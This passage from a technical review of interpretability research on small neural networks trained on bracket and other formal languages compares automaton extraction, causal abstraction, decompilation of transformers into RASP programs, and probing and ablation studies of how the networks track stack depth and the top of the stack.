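| SPiCe 4 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 14 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% |

On the first two languages, L* recovered exactly the right states and transitions, with four states for parity. Spectral extraction predicted just as well but needed at least 44 states. An n-gram model can't learn either language fully, because the next symbol depends on the whole prefix.

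The n-grams performed best on all six of the more difficult SPiCe languages, which included natural language, software and biology data. An n-gram is also a PDFA, with one state for each possible sequence of recent symbols. But the best n-grams for these six networks had between 44,533 and 186,601 table entries, too many to read as a grammar.

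## The case for intervening on the network and decompiling it into a program

An extracted automaton describes which strings a network accepts, but not how it computes its answers. To find out which procedure a network follows, researchers can change something inside it and see whether a proposed explanation predicts the effect on the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from the view behind this method, which comes from the philosophy of causation: explaining a behaviour means identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

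If a network uses a stored record of the stack top, changing that record from a round bracket to a square one should make the network close with `]` instead of `)`. Probe scores and attention maps don't test this.

### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation replaces a component, or one direction of the hidden state, with zero or another constant. Suppose a probe has found the stack top in one direction of the hidden state after `[()`. If the network still closes with `]` after that direction is ablated, it can get the information elsewhere.

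Attention knockout sets a head's attention weight on a chosen position to zero, so the head divides its attention among the other positions. Blocking the last symbol of `[()` from attending to the first shows whether the network needs to attend to the outer bracket at that point in the string.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. A researcher can save the vector at the first bracket of `[()` and insert it at the same place in a run on `(()`. If the network then predicts `]`, the later layers were still getting the outer bracket from the first position. Repeating this at each layer shows where the information moves.

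An interchange intervention is the same operation, tied to a hypothesis about the algorithm. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network for Dyck-(2,2) stores depth and stack top separately. The researcher runs the network on a base string, `((`, and a source string, `[`, and copies only the supposed stack top from the source run into the base run. The hypothetical algorithm now has depth 2 and a square stack top, so the only legal next symbol is `]`. The base alone would allow only `)`, while the source alone would allow `(`, `[` and `]`. If the network now allows only `]`, it has combined the two variables as the hypothesis predicts. Copying the entire final vector would be much weaker evidence, because it would carry over the source's whole prediction.

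### What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. Let V be a variable in the algorithm A, such as the stack top, and pair it with some part of the network N. For a base b and a source s, the requirement is

N(b, with V's part taken from s) = A(b, with V taken from s).

This must hold for every pair of strings and every variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs on which it holds. Ordinary accuracy covers only runs without interventions.

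*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement of this kind does not by itself locate each variable in the network. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable a separate block of the network. In trained networks these blocks are rarely sets of individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. Earlier work found no neurons that corresponded to the two intermediate answers, but it did find the answers after rotating the vector space.

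The function that performs this change of coordinates is called an alignment map, φ. It must be invertible, so that the researcher can apply it to both hidden states, swap the coordinates for V, and convert back:

h′ = φ<sup>−1</sup>(φ(h<sub>b</sub>), with V's coordinates taken from φ(h<sub>s</sub>)).

Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's, but the researcher still has to propose the algorithm. Decompilation instead tries to derive a program from the network's weights, without anyone proposing one first.

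### RASP

RASP is a small programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Its operations mirror the parts of a transformer. `select` determines which positions each position draws on, `aggregate` combines the information from those positions, and element-wise operations transform the result at each position separately.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect called D-RASP. A program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold the symbol and its position as vectors with a single 1. From a query variable v<sub>q</sub> and a key variable v<sub>k</sub>, `select` computes a score for each pair of positions,

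α(i, j) = v<sub>q</sub>(i)<sup>T</sup> A v<sub>k</sub>(j),

where A is a matrix written into the program. `aggregate` turns these scores into weights with the softmax function and takes a weighted average of some variable over the current and earlier positions. The last operation, `project`, converts variables into scores for the possible next symbols. The original RASP doesn't use softmax, and this difference is what allows D-RASP to reproduce a transformer's attention exactly.

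In a program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a network, these operations work together to copy strings in which no symbol occurs twice. The first `select` and `aggregate` pair records the preceding symbol at every position. The second pair finds a position whose recorded symbol matches the current one and retrieves the symbol there. If the string is `cab` and the network has just written `a`, the program finds the `b`, whose predecessor was `a`, and writes `b` next.

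### From weights to sixteen million lines

The translation from transformer to program is exact, provided one part of the transformer is linear. In the first layer, the hidden state at position i is E t<sub>i</sub> + P p<sub>i</sub>, where t<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>i</sub> are the values of `token` and `pos`, and E and P hold the network's vectors for symbols and positions. If M combines a head's query and key matrices, its attention score is

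(E t<sub>i</sub> + P p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup> M (E t<sub>j</sub> + P p<sub>j</sub>).

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes one `select`. The term that pairs symbols with symbols has the matrix E<sup>T</sup>ME, with one row and one column per symbol of the alphabet, however wide the network's hidden state is. A person can read directly from its entries how strongly one symbol attends to another.

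Layer normalisation is the obstacle, because its scaling factor depends on the whole vector and can't be computed for each term separately. Huang and colleagues replace that factor with a constant. If the replacement changes nothing, their theorem guarantees a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs as the transformer. In practice, the replacement is an approximation that works for only some networks.

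The resulting program is far too long to read, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. A one-layer network with four heads becomes 56 lines. Once the element-wise operations have been split by input, each further layer of four heads multiplies the number of variables by ten. The number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables, so a four-layer network becomes 16,201,616 lines.

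### Pruning the program

Most of these lines turn out to be unnecessary. To find out which, Huang and colleagues attach a gate to each connection and train the gates to minimise

(difference between the original and pruned outputs) + λ × (number of connections kept).

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A closed gate is an ablation because it replaces what would have passed through with a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input. A larger λ gives a shorter and usually less accurate program. The method avoids writing out all sixteen million lines by first pruning whole components such as attention heads, then the paths through the remaining ones, and finally individual query–key pairs.

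For the task of finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the 56-line program and the one with over sixteen million lines shrank to the same three lines, which average the symbols seen so far and choose the one with the largest share.

The next step replaces learned matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "key equals query", "key is one position before the query" or "all positions equally". This worked for only 34% of the `select` operations in the published programs, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the element-wise operations. The others keep their learned matrices or functions, which a person has to interpret from heat maps or sample inputs, so the result is a program that still contains pieces of neural network.

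Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of strings, and they choose the shortest successful program. A string counts as a match only if the program's and the network's predictions agree at every position scored in training.

### Which tasks decompiled

The networks were small GPT-2-style transformers with at most four layers and four heads per layer. Huang and colleagues trained them on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They trained many networks per task and kept at least the one that performed best on long strings.

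| Tasks | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, network length-generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, network did not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, network length-generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, network did not | 3 | 0 |

Some of the nine successes with formal languages provide little evidence about memory. The first Tomita language contains only strings of 1s, so the same next symbols are always legal and the program ignores its input. In another language, each string has some a's, then some b's, and so on up to e, and the program only looks up what may follow the current symbol. Decompilation succeeded for only three of the seven Tomita languages, whereas Weiss and colleagues had extracted correct automata for all seven from recurrent networks. The two results concern different architectures, but they suggest that a program is harder to obtain than an automaton.

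### A program that counts brackets

The languages also included four versions of Dyck with a single type of bracket and maximum depths of 2, 3, 4 and 12. The shortest program came from the network for depth 4, which has one layer and two heads. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
shares  = aggregate(select = none, value = token)
allowed = element_wise_op(shares)
scores  = project(allowed, identity)
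output  = sigmoid(scores)
```

With nothing selected, the first line gives every position equal weight, so `shares` contains the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and starting symbols in the prefix. The second line permits another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the share of the starting symbol. It permits a closing bracket if opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and the end of the string if the two are equal. The last two lines pass these results to the output.

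| Prefix | Start | Opening | Closing | May come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()` | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | `(` or `)` |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | `)` |
| `(())` | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | `(` or end |

The program measures depth in units of the starting symbol's share, as does the uniform-attention solution for Dyck-(2,2), which satisfies the balance condition. The programs for depths 2 and 12 are more complicated variants that weight opening and closing brackets differently.

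The second line is still a learned function. Huang and colleagues describe its rule from its behaviour on sample inputs, and the function may not separate cases as sharply as that rule does. At length 150, one extra or missing bracket changes the difference between the shares by only 1/151. This may be why the network was right on every string of up to 100 symbols but on only 98.3% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols.

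The rule also makes predictions about strings that were not used to find it. The networks were given only legal strings, and the rule has no equivalent of a dead state. After the illegal prefix `)(`, the rule would permit the string to end because the two counts are equal. Running a network on this prefix would show whether it does the same.

The language has only one type of bracket, so the program shows how a transformer can track depth, but not how it stores the order of different brackets.

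### Why some networks resisted

Huang and colleagues expected decompilation failures among the networks that didn't generalise to longer strings. An earlier conjecture holds that transformers generalise to longer strings on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If they do so because they have learned such a program, a network that fails on longer strings has probably learned something that no short program describes.

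Some direct evidence supports this. In the networks that could not be decompiled, pruning usually left a dense tangle of connections even when it kept the original layer normalisation. In a network learning to copy strings without repeated symbols, decompilation still failed when accuracy had reached 99.9% at the training lengths but only 81% on the longest strings. It succeeded at the end of training, when accuracy on the longest strings was 99%. Merrill and Tsilivis had likewise found that automata became easier to extract from recurrent networks as training continued.

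The failures may only reflect erratic behaviour on long strings, which no short program could reproduce. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, requiring the program to match each network only up to length 50. The method then decompiled three of them but still failed on the other three, even though almost all their answers up to that length were correct. So a network can give the right answers even when the method finds no short program that matches it.

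But a failure to decompile doesn't prove that there is no program. The network for brackets of depth 3 scored 100% at every length and still could not be decompiled, because it didn't tolerate the change to layer normalisation. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the depth-4 program would produce a program that recognises the depth-3 language. Either the depth-3 network uses another method, or it uses a similar one in a form that D-RASP can't express briefly. The link with length generalisation is also looser than the table suggests. When Huang and colleagues retrained ten networks per task from different random starting weights, two of the networks for an interleaved majority task could be decompiled, although none of the ten length-generalised.

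When decompilation succeeded, the results were fairly stable. All ten retrained networks for the most frequent symbol gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections.

### Small models and a 90% match

One objection is that the method has worked only on small networks with absolute position encoding, which gives each position its own learned vector. Many current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues reply that the theory of length generalisation is best developed for absolute positions, and that many of the extracted programs don't use `pos` at all. They doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, but think it might contain small programs for particular tasks, such as the copying program above.

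That is a reasonable hope, but size is a serious obstacle. The same count that gives sixteen million lines for four layers gives more than 10<sup>32</sup> for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all those lines, but it has not yet been shown to work on a network of that size.

A second objection is that a program with a 90% match can disagree with the network on up to one string in ten. The criterion is stricter than it sounds, because an error at one position makes the whole string count as a mismatch. If errors were independent, matching 90% of strings with 100 symbols would require agreement at about 99.9% of positions. The average match across the decompiled networks was also higher, at 95%.

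The more serious problem is that a high match can't establish that a program is faithful to the network. Someone who knew the rules of the depth-4 language could write a correct program for it without looking at the network. Since the network is right at least 98.3% of the time in every length range, this program would easily pass the 90% test, but it would disagree with the network exactly where the network errs. The main evidence that the network works like the decompiled program is that Huang and colleagues obtained the program by translating the network's weights and removing what made little difference.

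### Alignment maps that fit anything

The third objection is to causal abstraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is, under mild conditions, a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main conditions are that no two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer, that for each possible output every layer has some hidden state that leads to it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

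Like a powerful probe, an unrestricted map can compute the top of the stack even if the network never does. After the swap, it can return whichever hidden state produces the output that the algorithm requires, so the network can pass the test because of the map's computation rather than its own.

Sutter and colleagues showed this in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Using a flexible non-linear map, they aligned a sensible algorithm for this task with language models that had random weights and could not do the task at all, and the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. With linear maps, the alignment became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it followed the model's performance much more closely.

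An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant variable linearly. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can also mislead. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male (−1) or female (+1) and has no effect on anything. Suppose another direction controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). "The man" is then (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (+1, −1). Swapping their coordinates along the direction halfway between the gender and verb directions moves "the man" to (0, 0). This shifts its verb coordinate from −1 to 0, although both subjects are singular. A rotation can't push it any further in this example, but a linear map that also stretches the space can make the verb plural.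 It would then seem that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

They produced this effect in a real model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They then found a less obviously absurd case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, which they tested on two-digit addition. The variable was whether the units carry a one. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and in the best layer such swaps generally worked. But when they removed the whole two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The subspace could control the answer without being needed for it. (Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.)

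Geiger and colleagues respond to the 2025 theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm even under a contrived map, because the map lets someone control the network. But they deny that every such map is an explanation. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases, and there is no reason to expect a contrived map to do this. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this point, since their non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data.

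This is the better reply because it gives researchers something to test. It also suits formal languages, where researchers can train a map on short strings and test it on longer ones, or on unseen combinations of depth and stack top. But passing an interchange test is still not enough on its own, as was originally hoped it would be.

The objection applies less to decompilation, which doesn't search for an alignment map. Each line of the raw program corresponds to a path through the network, and the method's failure on the depth-3 brackets shows that it can't fit arbitrary programs to arbitrary networks. It still has some freedom, because Huang and colleagues train the gates, the constants and some of the element-wise functions to reproduce the network's output. Interchange interventions could test the resulting program. For example, a researcher could take the averages that the bracket-counting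 network computes after `((((` and insert them into a run on `(()`. If the extracted program is right, the network should stop permitting another opening bracket.

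## Whether information found by a probe is used by the model

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found. Two studies of transformers trained on bracket languages tested this by removing stack depth from the hidden states, and their results seem to conflict. The removal changed almost nothing in one study, but in the other the network then got almost no complete strings right.

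### Amnesic probing

The test behind both studies comes from *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). If a network needs some property for its task, removing the property from the hidden states should make the network worse at the task. To remove it, they train a linear probe and delete the directions that the probe relies on. For one direction, given by a vector w of length 1, the new hidden state is

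h′ = h − (w · h) w.

A new probe can often still find the property in h′. They therefore train another probe on the changed hidden states, delete its directions too, and repeat until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

They applied the test to BERT's final hidden states and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so accuracy was 94% before the test.

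| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

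Elazar and colleagues' main finding was that probe accuracy does not predict how much a property matters, as the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries are a clear case of information that a probe can find and the final prediction step does not need. The boundaries are not useless to BERT as a whole, because accuracy fell somewhat when they hid the word to be predicted and removed the boundaries from the middle layers instead.

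The size of the larger effects is doubtful. Removing the dependency labels meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden state. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments, and in two of them removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the targeted ones. They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, calculated from the average hidden state for that label. LEACE removes all linear information about a property with little other distortion. Without dependency labels, BERT's accuracy was 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, compared with about 94% after random removal. BERT does seem to use the labels, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87.

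### A network that seems to ignore depth

In English, nobody knows in advance which variables a correct prediction requires. For *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Aryan Sharma, Cutter Dawes and Shivam Raval instead ran the test on languages where these variables are known. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on Dyck-(20,10) and on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and a maximum depth of up to 18. Their main measure was long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets predicted correctly when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier. It was above 99.8% in all four harder languages.

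The probes were trained to predict three variables: the depth, the distance between two brackets in the string's tree, and the stack top. On Dyck-(20,10), predicted depth had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth. Distance was at best weakly decodable, since the correlation was only 0.35 and the squared errors were larger than if the probe had always predicted the average. The stack top was perfectly decodable. Where the network had to predict a closing bracket, about 98% of the second layer's attention also went to the stack top, the opening bracket that it had to match.

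Removing depth had no effect on long-distance accuracy in the harder languages. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed increasingly large subspaces from the main model. Removing eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 48.5 points for eight random directions. Removing 32 of the 64 directions lowered it by 46 points for distance directions and 75 points for random ones.

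Attention knockout gave a very different result. Blocking the second layer's attention to the stack top lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967 on average, while blocking a random position lowered it by 0.014. The random control is easy to beat, since a random position usually receives almost none of the attention. A better comparison is with guessing. Subtracting the reported losses from the original accuracies gives the third column:

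| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after knockout | Guessing among the bracket types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without this one connection, the networks did no better than guessing which bracket to close, so they have no second route to the stack top.

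Activation patching supports this. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network later chose the wrong closing bracket. They then copied in vectors from the original run at the position where the network makes this choice. Copying vectors from before the second layer's attention corrected none of the errors, and copying them from after it corrected all of them. The full correction was inevitable, because everything after that step happens separately at each position. The failure of the earlier vectors shows that the first layer had not already brought the bracket's type to this position in a form the network used.

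They also trained networks of the same design to choose a singular or plural verb in template sentences, with up to three distracting phrases between subject and verb. Accuracy was above 99%. In three of four training runs, blocking the second layer's attention to the subject lowered accuracy by about 50 points, again to chance level. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, so they had to block both layers to get this effect. The number of distracting phrases could be decoded on ordinary test sentences too, but the right verb never depends on how many there are, so this is a weak parallel to depth. The templates also remove every other clue to whether the subject is singular or plural, so the dependence on attention is unsurprising.

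### A network that fails without depth

*Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025), the probing study of Shuffle-k described earlier, explicitly left open whether the networks use the stack depths that the probes found. Singh tested this on one-layer transformers of the same kind by training a linear probe for the depth of one stack, then removing from the final hidden state the direction that accounts for most of the probe's weight matrix. On Shuffle-6, the share of strings that the network got completely right fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

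The collapse is partly due to the measure. A string counts as correct only if the network marks exactly the right set of legal next symbols at every position. A network that did this at 90% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 4% of 30-symbol strings right. In Singh's experiments, accuracy per position fell much less than accuracy on whole strings. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in another kind of network, where an ablation barely changed the accuracy of individual symbols but reduced the rate of valid paths by 32.5%. Singh's near-zero figure is therefore not comparable with the losses in long-distance accuracy that Sharma and colleagues measured.

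The network does depend on the direction, however, and the reason is simple. Its output layer gives a closing bracket the score

z = a · h + c,

where a is a vector of weights and c is a number, and it marks the bracket as legal if z is above zero. Removing w from h changes the score to

z − (w · h)(a · w).

The effect is large if much of the hidden state lies along w and w overlaps with a. The two are likely to overlap because the output layer of a Shuffle-k network is itself a linear probe that separates zero from non-zero depth, and a depth probe must find a similar separation. A random direction in 64 dimensions overlaps very little with a, which explains why the random ablations were harmless.

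Singh's result therefore shows that the output layer relies on the depth direction. Singh also calls the stack representation necessary for the model's internal computation, but the experiment can't show this. Singh removed the direction after the transformer layer had finished, so the change affected only the output layer. Singh calls an intervention in the middle of the network the natural next step.

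### What depth determines in each language

Depth also has different roles in the languages the two studies used. After `([` or `[(`, one round and one square bracket are open. In Shuffle-2, the next symbol can be `)` or `]` in both cases, because only the counts matter. In Dyck-(2,2), only `]` can follow `([` and only `)` can follow `[(`, although both prefixes have a depth of 2. The depths of all the stacks in Shuffle-k determine the complete set of legal next symbols, whereas depth in a Dyck language with several bracket types never determines which bracket to close.

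Depth determines two other things in Dyck-(20,10). At depth 10 another opening bracket is illegal, and at depth 0 the string may end but no bracket may close. Long-distance accuracy measures neither. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, by Dan Friedman and colleagues, uses a measure of the same kind, which scores only which closing bracket gets the highest probability. If removing depth lowered the scores of all 20 closing brackets equally, the network might end strings too early or open a bracket at depth 10, but the closing brackets would keep their ranking and long-distance accuracy would stay the same. So Sharma and colleagues could have found no loss even if the output layer used depth for everything that depth determines about the next symbol.

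### Depth before and after the stack top is found

The network could also need depth earlier, to find the top of the stack. In the two-layer design by Yao and colleagues, the first layer computes the depth at every position and the second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the right depth. Friedman and colleagues trained networks with the same number of layers and heads as those of Sharma and colleagues, also on Dyck-(20,10), and concluded that they had learned something similar to Yao and colleagues' design. The vectors that determine the second layer's attention were arranged by depth. When the networks failed on strings nested more deeply than the training strings, they often attended to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow, a mistake one would expect from a network that searches by depth.

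Sharma and colleagues, however, fitted their depth and distance probes to the output of the second layer. Attention has already found the top of the stack by that point, so removing the depth information that remains cannot show whether the second layer needed it a step earlier. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar mismatch between where information can be decoded and where it is used, in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the vectors at the objects' positions, but changing those vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the vectors did affect the answer, although the count was only weakly decodable from them.

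An appendix to the study by Sharma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took the directions found by their probes, removed the corresponding components from the second layer's queries and keys, and recomputed the attention. The attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.78 when they removed eight dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the probe directions help route attention to the stack top. This result is hard to reconcile with their main claim that only the stack top is causally used.

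The appendix doesn't prove that the network searches by depth either. It reports no comparison with random directions for this experiment, and eight random directions had been very damaging elsewhere. The probes were also trained on the second layer's output, but that layer computes its queries and keys from the first layer's output, where the same direction may carry different information.

### Removing a direction without removing the variable

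Both studies assume that ablation has removed the variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this assumption can easily fail. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and a probe uses the first copy. Ablation leaves (0, y). If the rest of the network also uses the first copy, accuracy collapses even though y is still there. If it uses the second, accuracy stays the same even though the network depends on y. A simple check is to train a new probe on the changed hidden states. In Jiang's transformers for a Dyck language with two bracket types, removing the depth probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe recovered depth as well as before.

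This weakens Singh's interpretation of the collapse as a sign that the network has no other encoding of depth that could compensate. The output layer's weights are fixed, so the layer couldn't switch to a second encoding even if there were one.

It also weakens the null results of Sharma and colleagues, and their own data contain an example. They removed the stack-top direction from the hidden state and found a much smaller effect than from the attention knockout. They took this to mean that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern rather than in its hidden state. That can't be right as stated, because the output layer receives only the hidden state, so the bracket's type has to be there for the network to choose the right closing bracket. A single direction can't hold all the information that distinguishes 20 types. Since the test gives a small effect for a variable that the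 network certainly uses, a small effect for depth is poor evidence that the network ignores depth.

Jiang instead removes many directions by iterative nullspace projection and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. In the same Dyck transformers, removing 32 of 128 directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, while removing random directions eliminated 4%. A new probe still predicted depth better than chance after 100 directions had been removed, so banning two or eight directions is unlikely to remove the depth information. However, these networks were trained to output depth, so they had to use it, as Singh's network did. The result doesn't show whether a network that matches brackets uses depth.

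Experiments on other networks have given mixed results. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removing probe directions did no more damage than removing random ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a single probe direction from a language model's hidden states changed its behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% when random features were removed.

### When stack-like attention appears

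The knockout results also bear on the claim in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that training does not typically produce stack-like attention. Wen and colleagues based this claim on networks trained on Dyck-(2,4). Sharma and colleagues used the same number of layers and heads, but in each of their four harder languages the second layer gave the stack top more than 98% of its attention. Friedman and colleagues found a similar pattern. The exception was one of the extra training runs by Sharma and colleagues, which ended with the specialised attention in the first layer.

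"Not typical" is therefore too general, although the theorem that many attention patterns can work still holds. Networks may be more likely to learn the stack pattern on the harder languages because uniform attention is less practical there. A head with uniform attention adds all the open brackets together, so the network has to distinguish every combination of type and depth within one vector. Dyck-(2,4) has 8 combinations, and the networks of Wen and colleagues had 50 numbers per position to represent them. Dyck-(20,10) has 200 combinations, with at most 64 numbers per position. A head that attends only to the top of the stack has to pass on just one of 20 types.

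Two other differences may contribute. The strings were shorter than 28 symbols in one case and averaged about 146 in the other, and uniform attention gives each bracket less weight in a longer string. Sharma and colleagues' networks also normalise each vector after adding the layer's input to it, and the proof that uniform attention can work at every length does not hold for this order of operations.

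Jiang's networks are a contrasting case that also fits this explanation. They only had to output the depth, which requires only a count, and all four heads in the first layer spread their attention almost evenly over the prefix, with some preference for recent symbols. Training one design with 2, 5, 10 and 20 bracket types, at a fixed width and string length, would show whether the number of types causes the difference.

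At least in Sharma and colleagues' networks, the attention map gives the right idea of how the networks find the top of the stack, but the knockout was needed to establish this.

### One design trained on both languages

The explanation that best fits these results is that both kinds of network use depth, but at different points. A counting network uses it to produce the answer, while a network that matches brackets uses it to direct attention and then mostly needs the bracket's type. No experiment described here has tested this directly. Both main studies removed depth from the hidden state only after the last layer, and they differ in language, number of layers and measure of success.

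A decisive experiment would train the same two-layer design on Shuffle-6 and on a Dyck language with six bracket types, then make the same changes to both. For depth, it should use a method such as LEACE that removes the whole linear encoding, confirm with a new probe that depth is gone, and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of equal size. It should score the choice of closing bracket separately from the decisions to open another bracket or end the string. The explanation predicts the following:

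| Change | Network trained on Dyck | Network trained on Shuffle-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove depth after the first layer | Attention misses the stack top and closing brackets go wrong | Errors, unless the second layer counts again |
| Remove depth after the second layer | Closing brackets stay right, but errors occur at depth 0 and at the maximum depth | The network can't tell which brackets may close |
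| Block the most attended position in the second layer | Choice of closing bracket falls to guessing | Little change, because a count draws on many positions |

The first change to the Dyck network, removing depth from the input to the second layer, matters most. If the attention still found the stack top, Sharma and colleagues would have a real case of a grammatical variable that is decodable but unused, unless depth was also encoded in a way that linear methods miss. If it could not, their null result would no longer conflict with the collapse Singh reported. The experiment would need several training runs per language, because the odd run put the search for the stack top in a different layer despite having the same design.

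## Whether an extracted automaton describes the network

The states of an automaton extracted from a recurrent network correspond naturally to regions of the network's hidden space. The hidden state and the next symbol together determine the next hidden state, so a region can behave like a state of a DFA. A transformer has no such running state, since it can attend to every earlier position again at each new symbol, so it is unclear what the states of an automaton extracted from a transformer represent.

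### Imitating the transformer with a recurrent network

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, regarded transformers as stateless and put a recurrent network between the transformer and the automaton. They trained BERT-style transformers to accept or reject strings from 16 regular languages. For each transformer, they trained a recurrent network to give the same answers and to end each string in a hidden state close to the vector that the transformer classifies. They then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network using the method of Weiss and colleagues, which combines L* with a partition of the hidden space.

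| Language | Transformer is correct | Recurrent network agrees with transformer | DFA agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 (no `000`) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary multiples of 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity (odd number of 1s) | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

In the last row, the DFA almost always agrees with the transformer, even though it was extracted from a recurrent network that agrees with the transformer only half the time. If all the figures refer to the same strings, the DFA and the recurrent network must disagree on about half of them, and on at least 23% for Tomita 6. The DFA would then be a poor description of the recurrent network in both cases.

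On Parity, the transformer probably gave nearly the same answer to every string. It would then score about 50% on a balanced test set, and a single-state DFA would match it. Extraction that ends too early can also produce a single-state DFA, so the 99.6% may be luck.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the DFAs were large, with around 30 states, for languages the transformers had not fully learned. They took this as evidence that transformers memorise long patterns instead of learning simple rules. But the extra states could equally have come from the recurrent network's imperfect imitation, and there is no way to tell from the experiment which explanation is correct.

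### Partitioning the transformer's last vectors

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the same method directly to the transformer, without the second network. They partitioned the vectors from which the transformer computes its output and extracted Moore machines, which are DFAs whose states can carry any label instead of just "accept" or "reject". The method therefore suits networks trained to predict the state itself or the set of legal next symbols.

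They argue that a transformer can compute the state directly from the whole prefix s, as the function δ̂(q<sub>0</sub>, s), where q<sub>0</sub> is the start state, without having to update it symbol by symbol. They also argue that if a transformer recognises a regular language correctly, it must be simulating a state in this way, and a recurrent network is redundant.

Extraction doesn't need a second network, but the vectors it partitions may not encode the state. If a transformer trained to predict the next symbol has identical vectors after `((` and `[(`, no partition can separate the two prefixes, even though the network treats them differently later. Adriaensen and Maene avoided this problem by training their networks to output the state.

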